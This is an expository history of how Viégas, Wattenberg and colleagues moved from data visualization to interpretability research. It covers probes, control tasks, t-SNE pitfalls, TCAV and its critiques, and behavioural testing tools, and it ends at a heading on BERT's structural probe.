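# How visualization researchers came to probe world models in transformers

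## The researchers, the two communities and the basic methods

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg are computer scientists who became known for data visualization and later turned to the inner workings of machine-learning systems. With colleagues at Google and Harvard, they built tools for inspecting data sets and models, studied how language models arrange words geometrically, and worked on Othello-GPT, a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Othello-GPT became a standard case in the debate over world models. Here, a network has a world model if an observer can use its internal numbers to recover the state of the process that produced the data. For Othello, that state is the arrangement of discs on the board.

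Studies of world models in transformers take part of their method from visualization research and part from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. The probe, a small classifier used in much of the research on Othello-GPT, came separately from machine learning and language processing.

### From public charts to neural networks

Viégas trained first as a designer and Wattenberg as a mathematician and computer scientist. They began working together in 2003, according to *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, an announcement from Harvard's engineering school. Wattenberg founded IBM's Visual Communication Lab in 2005 and managed it until 2010, according to his *About Me* page. Viégas worked there with him.

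The lab's best-known project was Many Eyes, a public website that opened on January 23, 2007. Anyone could upload a table or a text, turn it into an interactive chart and discuss the result with strangers. In *Many Eyes*, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2007) asked what happens when the audience for visualization grows, whereas visualization researchers who talked about scale usually meant larger data sets. Many visitors came through links from other sites, had no training, and left if they could not understand what they saw. The hardest problems were therefore more about design than engineering.

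The pair started their next venture, the visualization studio Flowing Media, in April 2010 and moved to Google four months later, according to the Whitney Museum of American Art's *Martin Wattenberg* and posts from those two months on the visualization blog FlowingData (2010). At Google's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they led a data visualization group called Big Picture, which became part of Google Brain, the company's machine-learning research team. In *Big Pictures with Big Messages*, Johnson (2012) reported their advice to other researchers not to "dumb down" the data, because users will explore complex detail if the designer handles it well.

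In *PAIR* (July 10, 2017), Wattenberg and Viégas announced People + AI Research, a Google initiative on how people interact with AI systems. They divided its work by audience: engineers and researchers, professionals such as doctors and farmers, and everyday users. Big Picture later became part of the initiative.

Harvard announced the appointments of Wattenberg and Viégas on November 2, 2020 (Harvard SEAS, *Martin Wattenberg*). Wattenberg was due to start in fall 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, a date The Harvard Crimson (2021) repeated that October. They now lead Harvard's Insight + Interaction Lab together and still hold posts at Google. The lab lists artistic exploration among its approaches, along with data visualization and mechanistic interpretability, which come from two different research traditions.

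### Two communities, and a third source

Explainable AI is research on making a model's decisions understandable to the people who use it or are affected by it. Researchers typically try to help an applicant, doctor or auditor understand a single decision, such as why the system refused a loan or flagged a scan. An explanation succeeds if it helps that person do something better, such as catch an error, contest a refusal or judge when to rely on the system, so the natural way to test it is a study with human participants.

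Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from the network and ask which internal computation produces an output. Their audience is mostly other researchers. They consider an explanation successful if it predicts what the network will do, especially when someone alters the part it describes.

An explanation can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. A loan applicant may learn all she needs from a chart of how the decision varies with income, even if it doesn't show the internal cause, and may have no use for a correct diagram of the relevant computation. The two communities overlap, though, and Viégas works in both. The Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* describes her as using interpretability methods "usually aimed at experts" to give ordinary users more control.

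Probing belonged to neither community at first. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, in which Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. They wanted a more detailed test of word vectors than using them in a larger application. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to a neural translation system to find out what syntax it had learned, since it had none built in, unlike older systems. That year Alain and Bengio proposed the same tool for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). All of these researchers turned to probing because the networks worked but nobody could tell what their internal vectors contained.

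### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots and Othello-GPT, processes a sequence of tokens. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and moves in Othello-GPT. A lookup table assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and the network adds information about the token's position in the sequence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Attention computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $l$ computes

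$$u_i = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_T^{(l-1)}\big)_i, \qquad h_i^{(l)} = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(u_i).$$

The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ for position $i$. A sequence of ten tokens in an eight-layer network produces eighty activations, each a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. After the last layer, the network converts the activation into a score for each possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

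Attention makes a word's activation depend on the words around it. The word "bank" enters the network as the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", apart from any difference due to its position. A few layers later the two vectors differ, because attention has added information from the neighbouring words to each. A vector that represents a word in a particular sentence is called a context embedding.

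To look at thousands of these vectors, a researcher has to reduce them to two or three dimensions, and every method of dimensionality reduction loses some information. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most, so it preserves broad linear structure and discards variation in the other directions. The method t-SNE keeps close neighbours close, but the sizes of its clusters and the gaps between them may mean nothing. UMAP also preserves neighbourhoods and often keeps somewhat more of the overall layout, but it too distorts distances and densities.

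These methods arrange points by their overall geometry, without taking a property of interest as input. A property that accounts for little of that geometry can be invisible in the picture even though the vectors encode it. With a probe, researchers choose the property first and test whether the vectors encode it.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a network encodes the difference between nouns and verbs. She runs the network on many sentences, stores each word's activation at that layer, and labels it "noun" or "verb". Without changing the network, she trains a separate classifier, called a probe, on the labeled activations. She then tests the probe on words held out of training. Researchers usually place a probe after each layer and compare the results, as *LPASS* (2025) describes in a study of software vulnerabilities.

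The linear probe is the simplest version:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights per label. Multiplying them gives one score per label. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Many probes also add a constant to each score before the softmax.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x = (2, 1)$, the noun row of $W$ is $(1, -1)$ and the verb row is $(-1, 1)$. The noun score is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the verb score is $-2 + 1 = -1$. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.88 for noun and 0.12 for verb. If the word was a verb, training shifts the weights to make that answer more likely. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the noun row to about $(0.82, -1.09)$ and the verb row to $(-0.82, 1.09)$, and the probability of "verb"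 doubles to about 0.25. Training repeats this over all the examples until the errors stop shrinking.

Geometrically, the original weights draw a straight line through the plane, and every activation whose first number exceeds its second falls on the noun side. With hundreds of dimensions the line becomes a flat surface, but the restriction is the same. A two-layer probe escapes it by inserting an intermediate step:

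$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 x)\big),$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Imagine that the activations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ belong to label A, and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ to label B. No straight line separates the labels, since both pairs have the same midpoint. Now let $W_1$ compute four sums: $x_1+x_2$, $-x_1-x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$. After $g$, either of the first two sums is positive only for label A, and either of the last two only for label B. $W_2$ can simply add them up, and the probe gets all four points right.

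Whether the two-layer probe's extra power is useful depends on what the researcher wants to know. A linear probe will miss a property if the activations encode it in a curved or conditional form, but a two-layer probe does some of the computing itself.

### Did the network encode it, or did the probe learn it?

The standing objection to probes is that high accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from the activations, as long as they lose no information about the input. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe might label "walk" a verb because it has memorized that the word usually has that label, without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence.

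Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task, a second task that a probe can solve only by memorizing. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags in their data, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. "Walk" might always be tagged as a determiner, for example. Because no fact about English predicts these tags, a probe has to identify each word and store its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

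They ran the comparison on ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, using activations from its first layer.

| Probe for part-of-speech tags | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable by their accuracy on the real task, but the large two-layer probe did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units removed much of its ability to memorize random labels and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. The linear probe, which many researchers had treated as a plain readout, also memorized a lot, getting 71.2% of the random labels right.

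The control also changed a conclusion about ELMo. A linear probe tags words more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity being easier to extract there.

Low selectivity does not show that a property is absent, because a probe that could have memorized its labels may not have done so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore treats such a result as inconclusive. The control itself may also be flawed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that elicits the property by prompting the model instead of using a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on a random-tag control, only 19.80 points below its real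 score. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The study concluded that the problem was the assumption that random labels keep the model's representations from contributing to the control score.

Belinkov also notes that control tasks of this kind work best for properties of single words. Researchers with other kinds of data have to work out what a probe could exploit in them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one adaptation. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying from early steps succeeds more often than copying from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among activations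 at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

A simpler and older check than control tasks is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Belinkov reports that probes can decode a good deal of information even from these untrained activations, so only performance above this baseline is evidence of what training added.

Some researchers reject the preference for weak probes altogether. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the best estimate of how much information activations hold about a property comes from the most complex probe available. As a point about information this seems right, but it makes the quantity less interesting. Activations are computed from the input $x$, and processing cannot create information about a property $z$, so

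$$I(z; h) \le I(z; x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The raw input always holds at least as much. A list of Othello moves, for example, already fixes the whole board. What a network can add is a form in which the property is easier to extract, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) accordingly describes the aim of probing as measuring "easiness to decode". On that view the limits on the probe are part of the measurement, and a result means little unless the researcher states them.

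### Decodable and used

Even a selective probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. The network may still not use that property when it computes its output. Belinkov calls the disconnect between probe and network a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the two separately and score the probe without reference to the network's own task.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in 2021 that probes can detect a property even when a model does not need it for its task. They built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models' activations. Other evidence on whether models use what probes detect is mixed. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tended to rely on properties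 that were easier to extract, and Tamkin and colleagues, who found that the layers where probes did best were not those that mattered most when the model was trained further.

Only an intervention can show whether a given network uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes the activation while the network runs, lets the remaining layers finish, and compares the output with her prediction. In the two-number example, she could replace $(2, 1)$ with $(1, 2)$. The probe would then give "verb" a probability of 0.88. If the network uses this distinction, its next-word predictions should shift toward words that follow verbs. If the predictions don't change, the later layers do not depend on what the probe found, at least not in that form. The network might hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or encode it along a direction that the probe only approximates.

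When researchers change an activation to test what it represents, they have to predict a specific effect on the output, because almost any large change will disturb the output somehow. A board game allows more exact predictions than ordinary text. If researchers flip one disc in a model's internal representation of an Othello board, the rules determine exactly which moves should then be legal.

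## 2016 to 2020: Tools for looking at data, embeddings and concepts

In 2016, Wattenberg, Viégas and their colleagues published pictures of a translation network's activations. Their paper on the What-If Tool, which tests how a model behaves, came three years later. These dates do not match a common story about the pair, in which they displayed data for years and later turned to the inside of models. Their 2020 keynote on their work at Google followed the order of that story, from the outside of a model to the inside. They started with Facets, a tool for browsing training data, moved on to the What-If Tool, and finished with directions in a network's activations.

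### The Embedding Projector

An embedding maps items, such as words, songs or images, to points in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016), which Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote, gives the example of an engineer who embeds songs for a recommendation system. The engineer might check that the nearest neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not a song from *Frozen*. The team interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about how they used embeddings. The interviewees wanted to inspect a point's neighbours and see large clusters, and some wanted to find meaningful directions. Earlier research had shown that subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "woman" gives a rough "female" direction. The team knew of no tool that helped people look for such directions.

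The Embedding Projector is a web application that draws the points in two or three dimensions. Users can rotate the cloud, zoom in, click a point to list its neighbours, or isolate a group and redraw it alone. The application offers PCA, t-SNE and a custom projection for exploring directions. For the custom projection, the user types two searches, and the program averages the points that match each one. The difference between the averages becomes an axis:

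$$a = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} x.$$

The dot product of $a$ with any other point gives that point's position along the axis. For 35,000 common email phrases, this view showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in a period and those ending in an exclamation point. In their keynote, Wattenberg and Viégas took 100 neighbours of the word "science" and arranged them between "man" and "woman". "Technical" landed closest to "man", while "religion", "stories" and "psychology" fell on the "woman" side.

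Any two searches define an axis, however, and every word falls somewhere along it. A user who tries enough pairs will eventually find an order that seems meaningful. The Projector had no check against this, and Smilkov and colleagues left automatic testing of such hypotheses to future work.

The Projector displayed whatever the user loaded, which could be data, such as handwritten digits listed as 784 pixel values each, or part of a trained model, such as a table of word vectors. Google also built the Projector into its machine-learning library, TensorFlow, where users could view any array of numbers saved with a model as an embedding.

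### Two misleading t-SNE plots

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) wrote *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* because people often misread the method's plots. They ran t-SNE on artificial data with a known structure so that readers could compare each plot with that structure.

For every point $i$, t-SNE gives each other point $j$ a probability of being its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

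It then arranges the points on the page so that neighbour probabilities computed from their distances there match the original ones as closely as possible. The program sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses that number, called the perplexity.

In one demonstration, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson made three clusters of 50 points and placed one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the plot showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. The formula suggests that this happens because, at low perplexity, a point has enough neighbours in its own cluster. Its $\sigma_i$ therefore stays small, and points in the other two clusters get probabilities near zero whether they are far away or very far away. At perplexity 50, a point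 has only 49 others in its cluster, so $\sigma_i$ has to be large enough to give weight to points in other clusters. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the arrangement well.

For another demonstration, they drew 500 points at random from a normal distribution in 100 dimensions, so the data had no clusters. At perplexity 2, the plot showed dramatic clumps, and a user adjusting the setting to bring out structure would probably have stopped there. At perplexity 30, the points spread out evenly. This plot was more accurate, because points from such a distribution lie near the surface of a sphere at roughly equal distances from one another.

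"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" (2016) recommends running t-SNE until the plot stops changing and comparing plots made with different perplexities. Some data also need repeated runs, because the result can change each time. In plots of a network's activations, if points stay together across settings, that is fair evidence that they are similar, but a wide gap between two groups is weak evidence of anything.

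### Pictures of a translation network

In 2016, Google's translation system was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It used an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), including Viégas and Wattenberg, trained one network on several language pairs at once. They changed only the data, starting each source sentence with a marker that named the target language.

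The network could then translate between languages it had never seen paired, which the team called zero-shot translation. A network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish scored 21.62 out of 100 for Portuguese to Spanish on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A network trained directly on that pair scored 31.50. Zero-shot translation raised the question of whether the network had learned an interlingua, a representation of meaning that does not depend on the language.

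The team looked at context vectors, the weighted sums of encoder activations that the decoder receives at each step of a translation. They collected 74 sentences, each in English, Japanese and Korean, and had a model translate each version into the other two languages. This produced 444 translations and 9,978 context vectors. They plotted the vectors in three dimensions with the Embedding Projector and t-SNE, giving all the points from one original sentence the same colour.

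The plot showed clusters, each of a single colour. One cluster held all the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, from all three source languages. The model had trained only on pairs that included English, so the translations between Japanese and Korean were zero-shot, yet they were in the same cluster as the others.

The model for Portuguese and Spanish gave a less tidy result. Here the team plotted 153 sentences, and many of the zero-shot translations formed a large region of their own. Those translations also tended to have lower BLEU scores. The team did not rely on the plot to measure this. They treated each translation as a path through the original 1,024-dimensional space, took $m$ evenly spaced points along each of two paths, $P$ and $Q$, and averaged the distances between matching points:

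$$D(P,Q)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(P_1,Q_1)+\mathrm{dist}(P_2,Q_2)+\dots+\mathrm{dist}(P_m,Q_m)}{m}.$$

Zero-shot translations tended to be worse the further they lay from the same translations made through a trained pair. The correlation was −0.42, so distance accounted for about 18% of the variation in quality.

The pictures are good evidence that, in one model, translations of the same sentence produce similar context vectors regardless of language. This conclusion depends on which points are neighbours, the property t-SNE preserves best. The pictures do not establish that the network encodes meaning in a language-neutral form. The team did not plot sentences with similar wording but different meanings, which would have shown whether meaning caused the clusters. As they note elsewhere in the paper, text in different scripts often shares numbers and names, so an expression such as "10km" may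 partly explain why the stratosphere sentences clustered.

The paper's claim is also stronger in the conclusion than in the abstract. The abstract says that the analysis "hints at" a universal interlingua, while the conclusion says the models "learn a form of interlingua representation between all involved language pairs". The Portuguese and Spanish result supports only the abstract's weaker claim.

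Johnson and colleagues came closer to an intervention in another experiment, where they replaced the vector for the target-language marker with a weighted mixture of two languages' vectors. The output usually switched from one language to the other at around equal weights. When they mixed Russian and Belarusian, one sentence came out in Ukrainian at some intermediate weights. This showed that the network used the marker's vector in a graded way. The team did not change the context vectors, so they did not test whether the clusters in their pictures affected the translations.

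### Testing a concept with TCAV

In 2017 the usual explanation of an image classifier's decision was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the score for a class. Kim, Wattenberg, Viégas and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that people do not think in pixels. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept that the user defines with examples.

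Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras. She collects pictures of striped things, such as shirts and ties, and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the trained network and stores the activation $f_l(x)$ of each picture $x$ at layer $l$. Then she trains a linear probe to separate the two sets of activations, a step Kim and colleagues support by citing Alain and Bengio. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points toward the striped side.

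Next she turns to pictures of zebras. The layers after $l$ convert an activation into a score $h_{l,k}$ for the class $k$, here "zebra". For each picture, she computes how that score would change if the activation moved very slightly in the direction of the concept:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l\big)-h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l.$$

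With two-number activations, the vector for "striped" might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the gradient of the zebra score for one picture is $(1, -0.5)$, the derivative is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, so a small push toward "striped" raises the score. If the gradient for another picture is $(0.5, -1)$, the derivative is $-0.5$ and the same push lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures, $X_k$, with a positive derivative:

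$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\left|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}\right|}{|X_k|}.$$

These two pictures alone would give a score of 0.5. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so a network that barely responds to stripes can score as high as one that depends on them. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size of the derivatives into account.

Even a set of randomly chosen pictures, treated as a concept, yields a vector and a score. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5 in a t-test, a kind of check that the Embedding Projector's custom axes lacked. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" received a high score for zebras, but the test eliminated it. Among the vectors that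 passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

TCAV shows more than a probe alone because its derivative connects the concept to the output. However, the derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, and the analyst never runs the network with an altered activation. Researchers later used latent saliency maps to study a similar question about board tiles in Othello-GPT.

### The caption experiment

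Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote a caption on each picture in a set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the set, every caption named the correct class. In others, they replaced some of the captions with random words. They trained four networks, each with a different share of random captions, and then tested them on pictures without captions. A network would still do well on this test only if it had learned to rely on the picture instead of the caption.

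The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks, and it also had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became noisier, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too.

The team then showed saliency maps to 50 people recruited online and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against relying on those maps for this question, but it isn't a direct comparison with TCAV, because people had to interpret the saliency maps, while the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the answer themselves.

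The researchers also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV gave fairly high scores at level 1 to small haemorrhages and aneurysms that doctors associate with level 2, and the network did often mistake level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give those signs less weight at level 1.

Wattenberg and Viégas described a tool that gives doctors some of that control. It searches for past cases similar to a given tissue slide, and sliders built on concept vectors let a pathologist ask for cases with more or less of a feature, such as fused glands. All 12 pathologists in a user study preferred it to a system that gave only a prediction and a confidence level, and they trusted it more. The tool therefore meets one standard of explainable AI, that it be useful to the person using it, but the pathologists'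 preference and trust do not show that the vectors capture exactly what the slider labels name.

### When the vector means something else

Kim and colleagues had seen that a vector's label can be incomplete. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. Goyal, Feder and colleagues based a serious criticism on this kind of overlap between concepts in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019).

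They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using bars that were red or green. When they balanced the colours across the two classes, the network ignored colour and TCAV gave it an importance of zero. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still ignored colour (recolouring a bar did not change the prediction), but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

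Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably misled the method. Most green bars were now vertical, so a vector that separates green from red may point partly toward "vertical". A push along it would then raise the score for "vertical", as the derivative indicates, but "green" would be the wrong name for the vector. Repeating the procedure with new random pictures would not help if those pictures had the same bias, because the significance test only removes unstable results and this one could be stable.

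The alternative that Goyal and colleagues propose is to change the concept in the picture and measure what happens to the output:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\right].$$

Here $I$ is an image, and $do(C=1)$ means making the concept present while leaving everything else unchanged. This is easy for the bars. It is much harder to replace a male doctor in a photograph with a woman in the same clothes and pose, so they trained a generative model to produce such pairs. They acknowledge that this model may learn the same misleading correlations.

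Been Kim, TCAV's lead author, was one of the critics. The original paper recommended a partial solution, which was to train the classifier on related concepts against each other, such as stripes against dots and meshes, instead of against random pictures. That sharpens a comparison between textures, but it would not separate colour from orientation in the biased set of bars.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller defence in *Explaining Explainability*. They agree that concept vectors can be entangled with other concepts, and they found that this made TCAV results uninterpretable in a skin cancer task. They also found that vectors for a concept at different layers do not have equivalent effects, and that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. They do not reject the method, but recommend computing vectors at several layers and checking that related concepts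 depend on each other in the expected way. This seems reasonable for exploration, but checking related concepts works only if the analyst has thought of the concept causing the trouble.

Even without a biased data set, the vector that best separates two groups can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show this in *Navigating Neural Space*. Suppose an activation is $(c+d,\ d)$, where $c$ is the concept and $d$ is unrelated variation. A good linear classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel $d$, so its vector points along $(1,-1)$. But increasing $c$ moves the activation along $(1,0)$, 45 degrees away. Pahde and colleagues propose using vectors that model the concept's signal instead of vectors that best separate the groups.

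*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, which subtracts the mean activation of the random examples from the mean activation of the concept examples. In the two-number case this gives $(1,0)$ if $d$ has the same average in both groups. The Embedding Projector calculates its custom axis the same way. This method would not solve the problem with the coloured bars, because the average green bar differs from the average red one in orientation as well as colour.

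### Tools that test behaviour

Wexler, Wattenberg and Viégas had all worked on TCAV when they and three colleagues published a tool that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a "black box" tool. It works with almost any model, including those whose internals a company does not share with outsiders. The team had also spent 15 months testing versions with users. To display internals, users would have had to write code for their particular model, and most did not want to.

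The What-If Tool lets a user open a data set, select one person's record, change a value and run the model again. It can also find the most similar record that received a different prediction. Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool with census data and two models that predict whether someone earns at least \$50,000 a year. They select a person on whom the models disagree and vary that person's capital gains to see how each model's prediction changes.

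The tool also lets users compare fairness criteria. In their keynote, Wattenberg and Viégas showed how these criteria can conflict, using an earlier simulation of bank loans to two imaginary groups. If the bank required the same credit score from everyone, it lent to 81% of the people in one group who would have repaid and 60% of those in the other. Setting different thresholds could equalize those rates or the overall rates of lending, but generally not both, and a map of the model's activations would not help the bank choose which to equalize.

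The team had hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups, but users needed a trained model and a data set, so most of them already had some experience with machine learning.

Google released a similar tool for language models in 2020. Wexler was one of its authors, but Viégas and Wattenberg were not. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) begin with questions about behaviour, such as when a model performs poorly and what happens if someone changes the input. In one example, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative was right about all 56 reviews containing the word "not". To test how robust this was, they edited the sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." When they removed "not", the prediction became strongly positive, as it should. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it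 became mildly positive.

They also tested a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to. In some sentences, the pronoun referred to a worker in an occupation where fewer than 25% of workers are women. The model was right about these sentences for 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female ones. A user can find a gap like this without knowing anything about the network's activations.

The Language Interpretability Tool displays some of a model's internals, including the embeddings at each layer and the attention weights. Tenney and colleagues used embeddings to trace an error in a summary, in which a model had written that a cricketer "was replaces as captain by former captain". They searched the training data for the 25 examples whose embeddings were closest to that of the faulty passage. The word "captain" appeared 34 times in those examples and "former" 16 times, which suggests that the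 model had picked up the phrase from them.

The What-If Tool lets a user change an input and run the model again. The same kind of test exposed TCAV's error about the coloured bars. When a user can edit a property directly, such as the colour of a bar or a word in a review, this behavioural test is more convincing than looking inside the network. Methods such as TCAV are most useful when nobody can make a clean edit, as with the texture of tissue on a slide.

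### The dates and the turn inward

Arranged by date, the work from these years does not move steadily from data to internals.

| Work | Year | What the user sees | Object of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Projector | 2016 | Any set of high-dimensional points | Data or internals |
| t-SNE essay | 2016 | Plots of artificial data | The display method |
| Translation pictures | 2016 | Context vectors, coloured by sentence | Internals |
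| TCAV | 2017 | A score for a concept's effect on a class | Internals and their link to the output |
| What-If Tool | 2019 | Predictions before and after an edit | Data and behaviour |
| Language Interpretability Tool | 2020 | Predictions, edits, embeddings and attention | Mostly behaviour |

In April 2016, before any of these appeared, Viégas and Wattenberg gave a keynote called "Seeing Machines Think" at a visualization conference, according to Google's *Big Picture Group* page. They were already interested in the inside of networks then, and in 2019, the year of the What-If Tool paper, they were also studying the geometry of BERT, a language model. They seem to have chosen whether to study a model's behaviour or its internals according to who would use the result. The What-If Tool was for people who had to decide whether to trust a model, while the translation pictures were for researchers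 who wanted to know how one worked.

The type of evidence did change later. In these years the team looked at activations, measured distances between them and computed derivatives. Apart from the mixed language markers, they changed only ordinary inputs while a model ran. The studies of Othello-GPT would depend on altering activations in the middle of the network.

### Distill

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* appeared in Distill, an online journal whose articles could include interactive diagrams. Readers could compare t-SNE plots at different perplexities instead of relying on one figure. The journal formally launched later, in 2017. By the following year, it had reached more than a million unique readers and its papers averaged 23 citations, according to Distill (2018). The editors saw its main service as legitimizing research in unconventional formats.

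Mechanistic interpretability researchers also published in Distill. *Zoom In* by Olah and colleagues (2020), which appeared there on March 10, 2020, set out the research programme on circuits. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Their main evidence was the connections between neurons. *Zoom In* was part of *Thread: Circuits* (2020), a series of short articles and commentary on the inner workings of neural networks.

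Besides a publisher, the two groups shared a collaborator and some code. Shan Carter, who created the Distill platform with Chris Olah, had helped to design the Embedding Projector and had written a paper with Smilkov, Viégas and Wattenberg on visualizing deep networks. By 2020 he was at OpenAI and had co-written *Zoom In*. The TCAV team used image-generation code from Olah and Ludwig Schubert, another circuits researcher, to check what their concept vectors represented.

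The community was small, and Distill's editors wrote in 2018 that social ties among its members created many potential conflicts of interest, so they often had to bring in independent editors. Distill (2021) announced a hiatus on July 2, 2021. The editors had become less certain that running a journal was worth the trouble when researchers could publish such articles themselves.

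## 2019: The geometry of BERT's embeddings

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It learned by filling in words that its developers had removed from ordinary text, without grammatical diagrams or dictionary definitions. BERT-base has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, while BERT-large has 24 layers and activations of 1,024. In 2019 Viégas, Wattenberg and five colleagues at Google studied how BERT's context embeddings arrange the words of a sentence and the senses of a word. They started from a probe that two Stanford researchers published that year.

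### The structural probe

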